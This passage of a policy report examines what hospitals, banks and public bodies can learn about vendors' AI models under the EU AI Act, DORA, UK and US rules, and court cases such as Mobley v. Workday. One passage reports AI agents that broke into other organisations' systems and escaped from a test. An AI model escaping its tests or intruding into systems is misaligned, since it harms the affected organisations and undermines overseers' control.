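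If the same hospital wrote its own instructions for the chatbot and used it to rank emergency patients, it would become the system's provider under Article 25(1), which covers organisations that give a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It could then request the Annex XII file, a two-page description of the model, as an integrator. But it would also have to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation and show that the system complies, and few hospitals would take on those duties just to get the file.

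Articles 13 and 25 of the EU AI Act are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply to emergency triage until December 2027. Until then, a hospital that wants the instructions for use required by Article 13 has to ask for them in its contract.

### A study of AI recruitment

Sorting job applicants is another high-risk use. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through what a company would need to prove if it built a recruitment system on someone else's model. They wrote it with developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. Their hypothetical system reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist for a human recruiter.

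One checklist divides the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 94 items and includes 488 questions to help a company gather evidence for them. One question covers what the system's score is meant to measure, how the system calculates it, and whether the company can follow the whole calculation, including the parts another company's model performs. A company using a closed model can justify its choice of accuracy and fairness measures and attach the developer's model card, while one using an open model can also document the steps that produced the score.

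Punzi and colleagues conclude that Annex XII requires too little information to support such evidence and that the Code's form has largely the same limits. The integrator must still show that the system complies, even if the developer holds the facts needed to do so. Deployers can then lack information they need as well. A rejected job applicant can ask the deployer under Article 86 to explain the main elements of the decision, but the deployer's human resources department cannot pass on information that its supplier never had.

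The study is a legal analysis, and nobody has yet measured how many of the 488 questions a company could answer from the Annex XII file alone. Several of the study's examples of evidence need only black-box access. For instance, a company can delete a university's name from a CV and see whether the score changes, or submit invented applicants who differ in one characteristic. Annex XII is also not quite the strict subset of Annex XI that the study describes, because only integrators are entitled to details of software versions and how the model works with other systems. The bank would benefit from wider disclosure because it might build or use such a system.

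Article 25(4) of the Act is meant to fill this gap. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Besides documents, technical access could include a test version of the model or records of how the model's developer routed a request. But the Act leaves the details to the two parties, and the developer usually has more bargaining power. A developer could also avoid the negotiation by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

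The AI Office may recommend model terms for these agreements but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. They point to two existing sets of clauses, one that a network of public buyers drafted with the Commission's support and one from the Society for Computers & Law. Both are voluntary, so a small software firm could propose them but not insist on them.

### The case for a shorter file

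Developers have good reasons to give integrators less information than they give the authorities. Any company that intends to use the model can request the documentation written for integrators, and some of those companies compete with the developer. Sending them all a full account of training methods and adversarial tests would make it hard to protect trade secrets and safeguards. The AI Office is a single recipient, and Article 78 requires it to keep the information confidential.

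Much of the longer file would not help the software firm anyway. The firm does not need to know how much energy the training used, and it would learn little about chest pain from the order in which the developer trained the model on different data.

These arguments are much weaker for evaluation results and bias checks. Developers already publish many evaluation results in system cards, so they can hardly treat all of them as secret. A summary of which biases the developer looked for and what it found would reveal little about how to build a rival model.

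An integrator can also argue that the law entitles it to more information. Annex XII lists what the file must contain "at least", and Article 53(1)(b) requires the file to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. If an integrator doesn't have enough information to comply, the developer has arguably not met this duty. The developer could reply that the same provision protects trade secrets. The AI Office would have to settle the dispute, and integrators can complain to it under Article 89. A hospital has no right to complain under that article, but it can complain to a national authority.

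### Who can inspect vendors

Regulators can go further than reading a file. The table compares the five main regimes.

| Regime | Who may inspect | What they may examine | Do deployers learn the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, then the model itself | No duty to tell them |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and data, with source code as a last resort | No general duty to tell them |
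| DORA | EU financial supervisors | Records, staff and premises of designated suppliers | Client firms learn of the risks |
| UK critical third parties regime | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Designated suppliers' services to finance | The supplier must inform customers |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Federal banking agencies | Services a supplier performs for banks | Client banks can usually get part of the report |

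Only the first two cover the hospital's suppliers. The others exist because a failure at one technology company could disrupt many banks at once.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over the Annex XI file and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 does not mention weights, but "other technical means" is broad enough that the office could at least try to ask to examine the model's internals.

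These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. A developer risks such a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access, and no hospital could put a comparable penalty in a contract.

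The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm works on data protection. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had not published a summary of their training content.

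The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A hospital that uses either company's models would want answers to all of these questions.

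Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, possibly because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market. If the exemption applies, regulators could have difficulty investigating problems that begin during development, which is when embedded evaluators hope to find them.

The publicly known uses of these powers are requests for information, not evaluations of a model under Article 92. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, so a hospital that wanted to know whether its triage assistant used an affected version would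 have had to ask its supplier.

### National authorities and source code

National market surveillance authorities supervise high-risk systems, including the triage assistant. Article 74 entitles them to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires. An authority can obtain source code only by making a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

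This order suits language models, but Article 74 may not cover their weights. Elsewhere, the Act expressly lets the bodies that certify some high-risk systems examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort. Article 74 refers only to source code, so a vendor could argue that national authorities have no right to the weights.

If the software firm does not hold the facts an authority needs, the authority can ask the AI Office under Article 75 to obtain information about the underlying model from its developer. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority investigating the case of the woman with the aching jaw could therefore reach the developer through the AI Office, which the hospital cannot do. For triage, this will matter only once the high-risk rules apply.

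### Europe's oversight of critical technology suppliers

DORA gives financial firms contractual rights against their suppliers, and it also gives supervisors direct power over suppliers that the financial system depends on. The three EU-level supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many important firms rely on a supplier, what those firms rely on it for, and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three authorities then becomes the "lead overseer" of each critical supplier.

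The lead overseer can demand records, question staff and inspect premises. An inspection outside the EU requires the supplier's consent, and the local authorities must not object, which would matter if the supplier kept its engineers and records in San Francisco. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a supplier with revenue of €50 billion a year, the daily maximum is

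50,000,000,000 / 365 × 0.01 ≈ €1.4 million

or about €250 million over the full six months.

The overseer ends its work by issuing recommendations, which the supplier has 60 days to accept or explain why it will not. National supervisors must tell the banks concerned about the risks behind the recommendations, and the banks must take those risks into account. As a last resort, a national supervisor can order a bank to stop using the service. A bank therefore learns about risks found in an inspection it could not have carried out itself, although it does not receive the inspectors' full file.

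The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of three AI developers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a model through one of these clouds may benefit from oversight of the cloud service, such as how it handles outages and who can access customers' data, even if nobody has examined the model.

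### The UK regime

Britain has a similar system, under rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then demand information, commission a report from an outside expert and open an investigation. The supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers, and give customers enough information to manage the risks.

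Under these rules, a designated supplier may not suggest that regulators have approved or endorsed it. Designation means only that the supplier's failure would be dangerous, but without this ban, its sales staff could present designation as a mark of quality.

The powers apply only to companies the Treasury has designated. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no companies in the regime's first year, and said it wanted major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. Until the Treasury designates an AI developer, British banks have to rely on whatever their contract with that developer allows.

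### US examinations of bank suppliers

The United States has had a version of this power since 1962. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement* notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has reminded suppliers of this power. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) set out how the agencies jointly examine technology suppliers and forbid them to charge a supplier for an examination.

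The law covers bookkeeping, statistical and "similar functions". Scoring loan applicants with an AI model could reasonably count as a statistical function, but the developer's lawyer might argue that the developer only supplies a tool and that the bank performs the function. The agencies do not publish a list of the companies they examine, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer is among them.

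Examiners write a report on the supplier, and banks that were its customers at the time of the examination can usually obtain part of it. A bank still choosing a supplier cannot, although it could benefit most from the report. Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC* reports that the Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, asked the OCC for better access to supervisory information about suppliers, arguing that this would reduce duplicated checks and help banks negotiate.

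The OCC had asked for those comments in late 2025. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2025) counts AI among the essential functions that small banks buy from outside suppliers, and recognises that mergers among suppliers have weakened banks' bargaining power. In August 2026, the OCC (2026) proposed allowing more disclosure of its confidential information in limited circumstances. The change could help banks if the final rule covers examinations of suppliers.

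On 11 September 2026, four agencies announced draft guidance on how banks should manage suppliers, along with a statement on how the agencies supervise certain services that core providers sell to small banks (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Core providers run the banks' main account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the agencies think these providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks on suppliers.

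The statement is about core providers, not AI developers, but small banks increasingly get AI through their core provider, as the hospital gets it through the software firm. Closer supervision of the provider could therefore reveal how it chose and tested a model, though it would not necessarily extend to the developer. One of the four agencies, the National Credit Union Administration, cannot examine suppliers directly because its authority to do so expired in 2001.

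The guidance is still a draft, and the agencies extended the comment period in November, according to an OCC list of bulletins. On 4 November the OCC also issued a supervisory framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

### Regulators as a substitute for deployers

If a regulator can examine a model, separate inspections by thousands of hospitals and banks may seem unnecessary. A regulator can employ specialists that a hospital cannot afford, and it has a legal duty to keep secrets, which gives developers some reason to trust it. It can also compel an answer, whereas a small bank has little leverage over its supplier and may face exit fees if it leaves, as PYMNTS reports is the case with core providers.

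The supply of specialists is smaller than this argument assumes. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has more than 30 developers to supervise, so there is about one person for each, and a large developer may release several models a year. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but it will compete for them with the companies it supervises.

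Regulators also look for different problems than deployers do. The AI Office can evaluate models to investigate breaches of the developer's duties and risks to the EU as a whole, such as help with cyberattacks. Financial supervisors want to know whether a supplier could fail and cause many banks to fail too. A model that raises none of these concerns could still have a fault that matters to a deployer, such as underrating jaw pain in women.

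Even an inspector who cared mainly about patients could not answer some questions from the vendor's offices. Epic's original sepsis model was the same at every hospital that used it, and only the hospitals had the records that showed where it was failing.

Another problem is that regulators may not tell deployers what they find. They have to protect trade secrets, and they may reasonably keep a security flaw confidential until the vendor has fixed it. A hospital that hears nothing cannot tell whether inspectors found no fault, found one and kept it confidential, or never looked, so their silence is not evidence that a model is safe. The hospital also remains responsible for its patients in the meantime.

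Under DORA, a regulator can pass on a warning without handing over the supplier's files. A similar notice about a model might name the affected versions and briefly describe the fault, which would be enough for a hospital to run its own test or switch the product off. However, DORA's warnings go only to financial firms, and the AI Act does not require a regulator that has evaluated a model under Article 92 to warn everyone who deploys it.

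Regulators are most useful for establishing facts that are the same for every customer and that only the vendor holds, such as whether it changed a model without notice or left bad results out of its documentation. A hospital's own tests might suggest that the model had changed, but they could not show what the vendor knew or when.

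## Does answering for a model require the right to inspect it?

The software firm, the developer and sometimes a regulator know things about the triage assistant that the hospital does not, yet the hospital has to answer to the family of the woman with the aching jaw. The usual argument for inspection rights starts from this mismatch and concludes that an organisation should be able to examine a model it must answer for.

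### Three senses of accountability

People use "accountable" for three duties. The hospital may have to explain to the family why the assistant rated the woman as non-urgent. It may have to pay for the harm. It may also have to prevent the same thing from happening again, for instance by changing how nurses use the assistant or switching it off.

Compensating the family, explaining the decision and preventing another mistake each require different information. An insurer can pay the family before anyone knows what went wrong. The hospital needs the records of that night to explain the decision. Prevention requires test results and notice of changes, so that the hospital learns about the fault before another patient arrives. A vendor's promise to cover the hospital's losses helps with the payment, but not with the explanation or prevention.

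### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The deployer answers for what it does with the model.
2. No one can properly answer for what they could neither know nor control.
3. Without inspection, the deployer can neither know nor control enough.

So the deployer needs inspection rights.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that something is wrong when a deployer has to answer for a model it cannot inspect. A legislature or court could fix this by letting the deployer inspect the model, but it could also make the vendor answer for the model instead, or stop the deployer from using it. Courts have tried both alternatives.

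### Could the vendor answer instead?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in *Mobley v. Workday* but let others proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley had alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than mechanically applying an employer's criteria. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

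Workday says that it "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In court filings of 10 November 2026, it argued that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that most of the 15,000 applicants have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also said that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear Workday's request to break up the group on 9 March 2027. Claims under California law are also going ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. These rulings decide which claims may proceed and don't settle whether the software discriminated.

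A win for Mobley would not free the employers from liability, because the agency theory makes the vendor liable alongside them. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, disputes over who reimburses whom, and further claims against employers. Chang would hold only the employer liable when the supplier provides just a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone, or when the employer runs a published model itself. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. US bank regulators likewise hold banks responsible even if a supplier refuses them access.

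The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has placed the duty to explain on a vendor. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, had said that the banks made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned in part that the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't have the information. After this ruling, a loan applicant can get an explanation from the company that calculated the score, and the bank does not have to inspect anything first.

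This solution would work less well for the hospital. The software firm produces the urgency level, but the developer holds some of the facts behind it, so the firm could lack information it needs, as the bank did. The firm also cannot explain what the nurse saw or why she agreed. And if nurses often overrule the assistant, the firm could argue that they do not draw strongly on it.

The first premise therefore holds. Lawmakers and courts can make the vendor answerable as well, and can occasionally move one duty to it, but the deployer usually remains answerable.

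### Strict liability and the freedom not to deploy

The second premise is false if "answer" means "pay". An employer has to pay for injuries that its staff carelessly cause at work, even if it trained and supervised them well. This is a form of strict liability, or liability without proof that the defendant was at fault. The usual justification is that a business that profits from an activity should bear its costs, and can insure against them. A hospital could pay for its AI assistant's mistakes on the same basis without seeing any logs.

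The premise holds up better for the other two duties. Nobody can honestly explain a decision using facts they never had. It also seems unfair to blame a hospital for failing to prevent a fault it could not have discovered.

A critic could reply that the hospital could always have prevented the harm by not using the assistant. It chose to use a product it could not check in treating patients, and it can properly answer for that choice. Chang makes a related point about employers that use Workday, who cannot inspect its decision rules but can end the contract, disable features, audit the outputs and override individual results. The hospital has the same powers, so it has some control over the assistant even without inspecting it.

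This is a good reply where the hospital has a real alternative. If every vendor refuses inspection, the hospital can only go without an assistant, which could also harm patients if the assistant catches heart attacks that tired nurses miss. A small bank that gets its AI through its core banking provider may not even be able to go without it.

Whether vendors refuse to give access depends partly on what customers will accept. If the law barred hospitals from buying a triage product without full access to its logs, the first vendor to open its logs could win all their business. A single hospital cannot create that incentive by refusing to buy. If every vendor refuses access, that is therefore a reason to set the same rule for all deployers rather than leave each one to bargain alone.

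### Is testing from outside enough?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The third premise faces the same objection. The Michigan researchers found that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, and they didn't need to see inside the model to do so. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent harm may need little more than good tests and notice of every change to the product.

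Tests can measure how accurate a model is on average, but they provide much less information about a single decision. An applicant rejected by a bank's lending model cannot tell from its average accuracy, however high, whether someone entered her income incorrectly.

The Houston school district had this problem with its teachers. From 2011 it rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical system belonging to the software company SAS. The system compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

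index = score / standard error

If a teacher's students fell 3.3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's index would be −2.2. Teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. A teacher at −1.99 was therefore rated higher than one at −2.01, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

These ratings had serious consequences. For several years, student results made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective. SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The district admitted it did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to verify them.

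The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed part of the case to continue. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away a protected job, and the teachers had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed after drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because nobody had kept them.

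Smith rejected the union's separate claim that using the scores was irrational. The teachers' own expert had accepted that a score was correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. A system can therefore be accurate enough on average to justify a policy, even if a teacher who cannot check her own score has a valid complaint about losing her job over it. Outside testing could have improved the evidence about the system's average accuracy, but it would not have settled that teacher's complaint.

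The district settled before trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, which was on the winning side, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

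Houston supports the third premise but counts against the conclusion that deployers need inspection rights. Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone. Reading the code would not have been enough either, since the teachers' expert saw far more of it than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The teachers needed someone with all the data to redo the calculation, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' students. Correcting one score could change them all, and the district said it would have to pay for the whole analysis again.

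The triage assistant is easier to check in this respect because one patient's urgency level does not depend on other patients' levels. If the hospital had a complete log entry and could rerun the case, it could explain much of what happened without seeing the weights.

The Houston ruling also has limited reach because the constitutional right to a fair procedure applies to public bodies, so a private hospital would not face the same claim. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed a judge to consider a secret COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. Cen and colleagues note that Loomis could see and dispute his answers and his scores, which the court considered sufficient. The sentencing judge had also weighed other factors. Houston's lawyers argued that the teachers' scores were only one factor too, but Smith did not believe this, given the district's targets for removing teachers.

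### Barriers to evidence in court

A deployer or an injured person with no right to inspect a model can ask a court to make the vendor produce the evidence. Cen and colleagues examined disputes over AI and older automated systems and found that such requests often fail early. The person asking has to show why the evidence is necessary, which is hard without having seen it, and the company holding it can demand a better justification. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof". In 24 cases, defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, and the courts refused to order its release in 21.

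Cen and colleagues identify seven sources of asymmetry between the two sides. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital.

| Source | What it lets a party do | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test the system directly | Can enter cases, but cannot see inside |
| Data | Check what the developer trained and tested the model on | Has only its own patients' records |
| Documentation | Learn about design decisions | Has what the vendor chooses or has to share |
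| Logs | See how the system behaved in use | Has the nurse's note and the urgency level |
| Expertise | Ask precise questions and rebut technical claims | Has doctors, but few AI specialists |
| Computing power | Run large tests or retrain a model | Has little |
| Infrastructure | Use ready-made tools for analysis | Has little |

Arguments about access usually concern the first four. Cen and colleagues consider the last three critical too, but a right to inspect alone does not help with them.

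Buying a model instead of building one makes evidence about it harder for plaintiffs to get. A developer that is not a party to a lawsuit has more protection against disclosure orders. In Houston, the district refused requests for the algorithms because SAS held them. In the Mobley case, Workday has refused to produce data on how applicants fared, saying the employers possess the data, although they are stored on Workday's servers. The vendor and the deployer can therefore each refer a plaintiff to the other.

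Sometimes there are no test results to inspect. The court in the Mobley case accepted Workday's statement that it had no evaluation data. In an Idaho case about a tool that set disability budgets, the state had to disclose how the tool worked, and it emerged that officials had never tested it for accuracy or bias. A deployer may need the right to have tests run as well as to see the results.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. First, the judge asks whether the person requesting access cannot prove the claim now but could with the other side's resources. Second, the judge compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic facts of the claim. The request passes if

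benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of minimum / risk of minimum

The benefit of inspecting a model is what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the model holder's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. The holder can also offer a less risky substitute that serves the same purpose.

Suppose the woman's family claims that the assistant underrates women. The minimum inspection might be to run matched cases through the product, with a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $10,000. Any further request would then need a benefit-to-risk ratio above 10. A request for the logs of similar patients, with a benefit of $300,000 and a risk of $20,000, has a ratio of 15 and passes. The weights might cost $50 million to reproduce. If a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the risk is $10 million. Dividing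 $50 million by $10 million gives a ratio of 5, so a request for the weights fails.

These figures are invented, but they show a weakness in the test. If the judge put the chance of a leak at 0.1%, the ratio for the weights would be 50 and the request would pass, even though the family might learn little more from the weights than from the matched cases. Cen and colleagues recognise that the second step can overstate the benefit, and rely on the third to correct it.

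The third step reflects their view that one kind of access can often replace another, as extra data did in the lie-detection experiment. That weakens the third premise, because the hospital may need some access without needing any particular kind. But the test is for lawsuits, which mostly come after the harm. It can help a hospital explain the harm or a family win compensation, but it can't prevent the first injury.

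### False comfort and shifted blame

Inspection rights could also make things worse. If a hospital sends two of its IT staff to the software firm for a day, they will probably find nothing, and the hospital may then trust the assistant more. After an injury, the firm could shift blame to the hospital by arguing that it had every chance to find the fault, even though the hospital could not understand the product.

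Something similar happened in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues describe. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. This counted as access, but the newspapers had to do the technical work themselves on an unfamiliar system. The Times had spent more than 150 hours on the search when the programs and results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other, and OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself.

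The objection is much stronger for code and weights than for logs. Hospital staff could learn very little from a file of weights, but a doctor reading the log could see that the nurse had typed "jaw pain" and that the assistant's answer never mentioned the heart. For code and weights, the hospital can appoint an expert or share one with other hospitals, and it can require the firm to run the tests the expert asks for.

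The terms of access matter too. In one of the TrueAllele cases, in New Jersey, the vendor offered to let an expert read the code under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The terms also included an automatic $1 million penalty and required $3 million of insurance. The court found that they made a meaningful review impossible. A hospital that inspected a model on such terms would be open to blame for missing faults it had little chance of finding.

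The hospital already carries much of the blame, so giving up the right to inspect would not protect it. Its contract can state that the vendor's liability stays the same whether or not the hospital inspects. A court could still ask why the hospital never looked at a log it was entitled to see, and should be free to ask. The Post Office, for example, often failed to request records that could have cleared its subpostmasters. But a court should expect a hospital to notice only what its staff, or an expert it could reasonably have hired, would have understood.

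## Which rights banks, hospitals and public bodies need

A hospital can bargain better with its suppliers by first considering how an AI model may fail it, then working out which right would reveal or remedy each failure while exposing as few of the vendor's secrets and taking as little of the vendor's staff time as possible. If it asked for everything, it would get little of it and be able to use even less.

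### Six failures and the rights that address them

| Failure | Least intrusive right that would reveal it | What would remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local accuracy | Permission to test the product on the deployer's own cases | A local alert setting, retraining, or exit without penalty |
| Unequal errors | Permission to test by group and pool results with other customers | A duty on the vendor to investigate and correct |
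| Silent change | Notice of changes, and permission to repeat a fixed set of tests | A pinned version, with old and new side by side before a switch |
| Hidden instructions | One reading of the system prompt, then its fingerprint in every log entry | Notice of edits, and a way to have one reversed |
| One unexplained decision | The complete log entry and a rerun of the case | A fresh decision by a person |
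| Vendor withdrawal | The name and end date of every model in the product | A tested backup, and escrow for the integrator's own program |

An organisation needs the least from a vendor when the problem is poor local accuracy. The Michigan researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with their own patients' outcomes and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They needed Epic only to tell them how it had defined sepsis, so that they could explain the result. The organisation can often fix the problem itself, for example by changing the alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the newer version, Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. If no threshold gives acceptable results, the hospital needs the right to end the contract.

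Unequal errors also show up in a model's outputs, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped an auditor measure them more than access to the internals did. The difficulty is finding enough cases. Suppose the triage assistant underrates 5% of men with heart attacks and 10% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about

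(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

heart attacks in each sex. A hospital that treats 100 women with heart attacks a year would take more than four years to collect them. It could pool results with other hospitals, or it could invent notes and change only the patient's sex. Either choice is defensible. Invented pairs are quicker, but they would miss a model that underrates jaw pain in everyone, which would still harm women more because they report jaw pain more often during a heart attack. Only the vendor or the developer can retrain a closed model, so the remedy has to be a duty to investigate and correct. If the vendor denies the fault, an independent expert could search the training data or train a probe on the developer's servers. This is the only row in which access to a model's internals has a plausible role.

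Which safeguard against unannounced model changes is least intrusive depends on what "intrusive" means. A deployer worried mainly about confidentiality could reasonably put hardware attestation first, because it reveals no secrets. Notice of changes and a weekly test cost much less and are probably the better choice for a hospital, since a test can also detect faults that attestation would miss. Pinning the current version and running it alongside any replacement for a period gives the hospital time to test the new one.

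A deployer could test the whole product for hidden instructions without reading them, as the US government's standard contract clause allows. This is defensible for instructions that affect the product's main task. It would probably not have caught the edit to Grok's prompt, because testers would be unlikely to check whether a chatbot mentions South Africa when asked about baseball. To find instructions like that, the deployer has to read the prompt. A software firm that fears copying could show the deployer the prompt once, before the sale, and afterwards include only its fingerprint in each log entry. The deployer would then know when the text had changed and could ask to see the new version.

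To explain one decision, the hospital needs the log entry and the ability to rerun the case without the suspect words. The rerun is better evidence than the model's written reasoning. Who should hold the log is open to argument. A hospital that keeps the log avoids depending on the firm's cooperation, as the Post Office did on Fujitsu's, but has to protect records of thousands of patients' symptoms. A small clinic with poor security might reasonably leave the log with the firm and keep only fingerprints. Neither arrangement would have been enough for Houston's teachers, because their scores depended on other teachers' students.

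Inspection does little to protect an organisation against a vendor withdrawing its model. No audit would have predicted the government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. With a list of the models inside a product, a hospital can at least see what it depends on. It could reasonably choose either a second closed model or an open-weight one as a backup.

The table leaves out hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers, because hospitals and banks cannot realistically search for it themselves. They need regulators or embedded evaluators to search for it, and they need a right to be told the result.

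### Banks

US banks have checked suppliers' models for longer than most hospitals or public agencies have. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to require evidence from vendors about a model's design and intended use, and said vendors should provide test results. The two agencies and the FDIC replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data and methodology, but still treats validation of a vendor's model, by the bank or an outside party, as an important part of managing risk.

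Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it. The bank can do most of the comparison and monitoring without the vendor's secrets, which fits the first row of the table.

But a bank's own records show repayment only for the people it lent to, so a model that turns away good borrowers can look excellent. To check for this, the bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, or compare the model with another one, a method the guidance mentions for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. This gap in their records gives banks a better case than hospitals for asking how the vendor chose its development data.

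The new text gives banks less support when they make requests of vendors. It has only two paragraphs on vendors, and neither tells banks to require anything from a vendor. The 2011 guidance also told banks to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable, which the new section does not mention. At the banking associations' roundtable, banks had worried about losing this kind of wording from regulators, because they quote it to reluctant suppliers.

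The guidance is also hard to enforce and narrow in scope. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank decides what controls these systems need as part of its general risk management.

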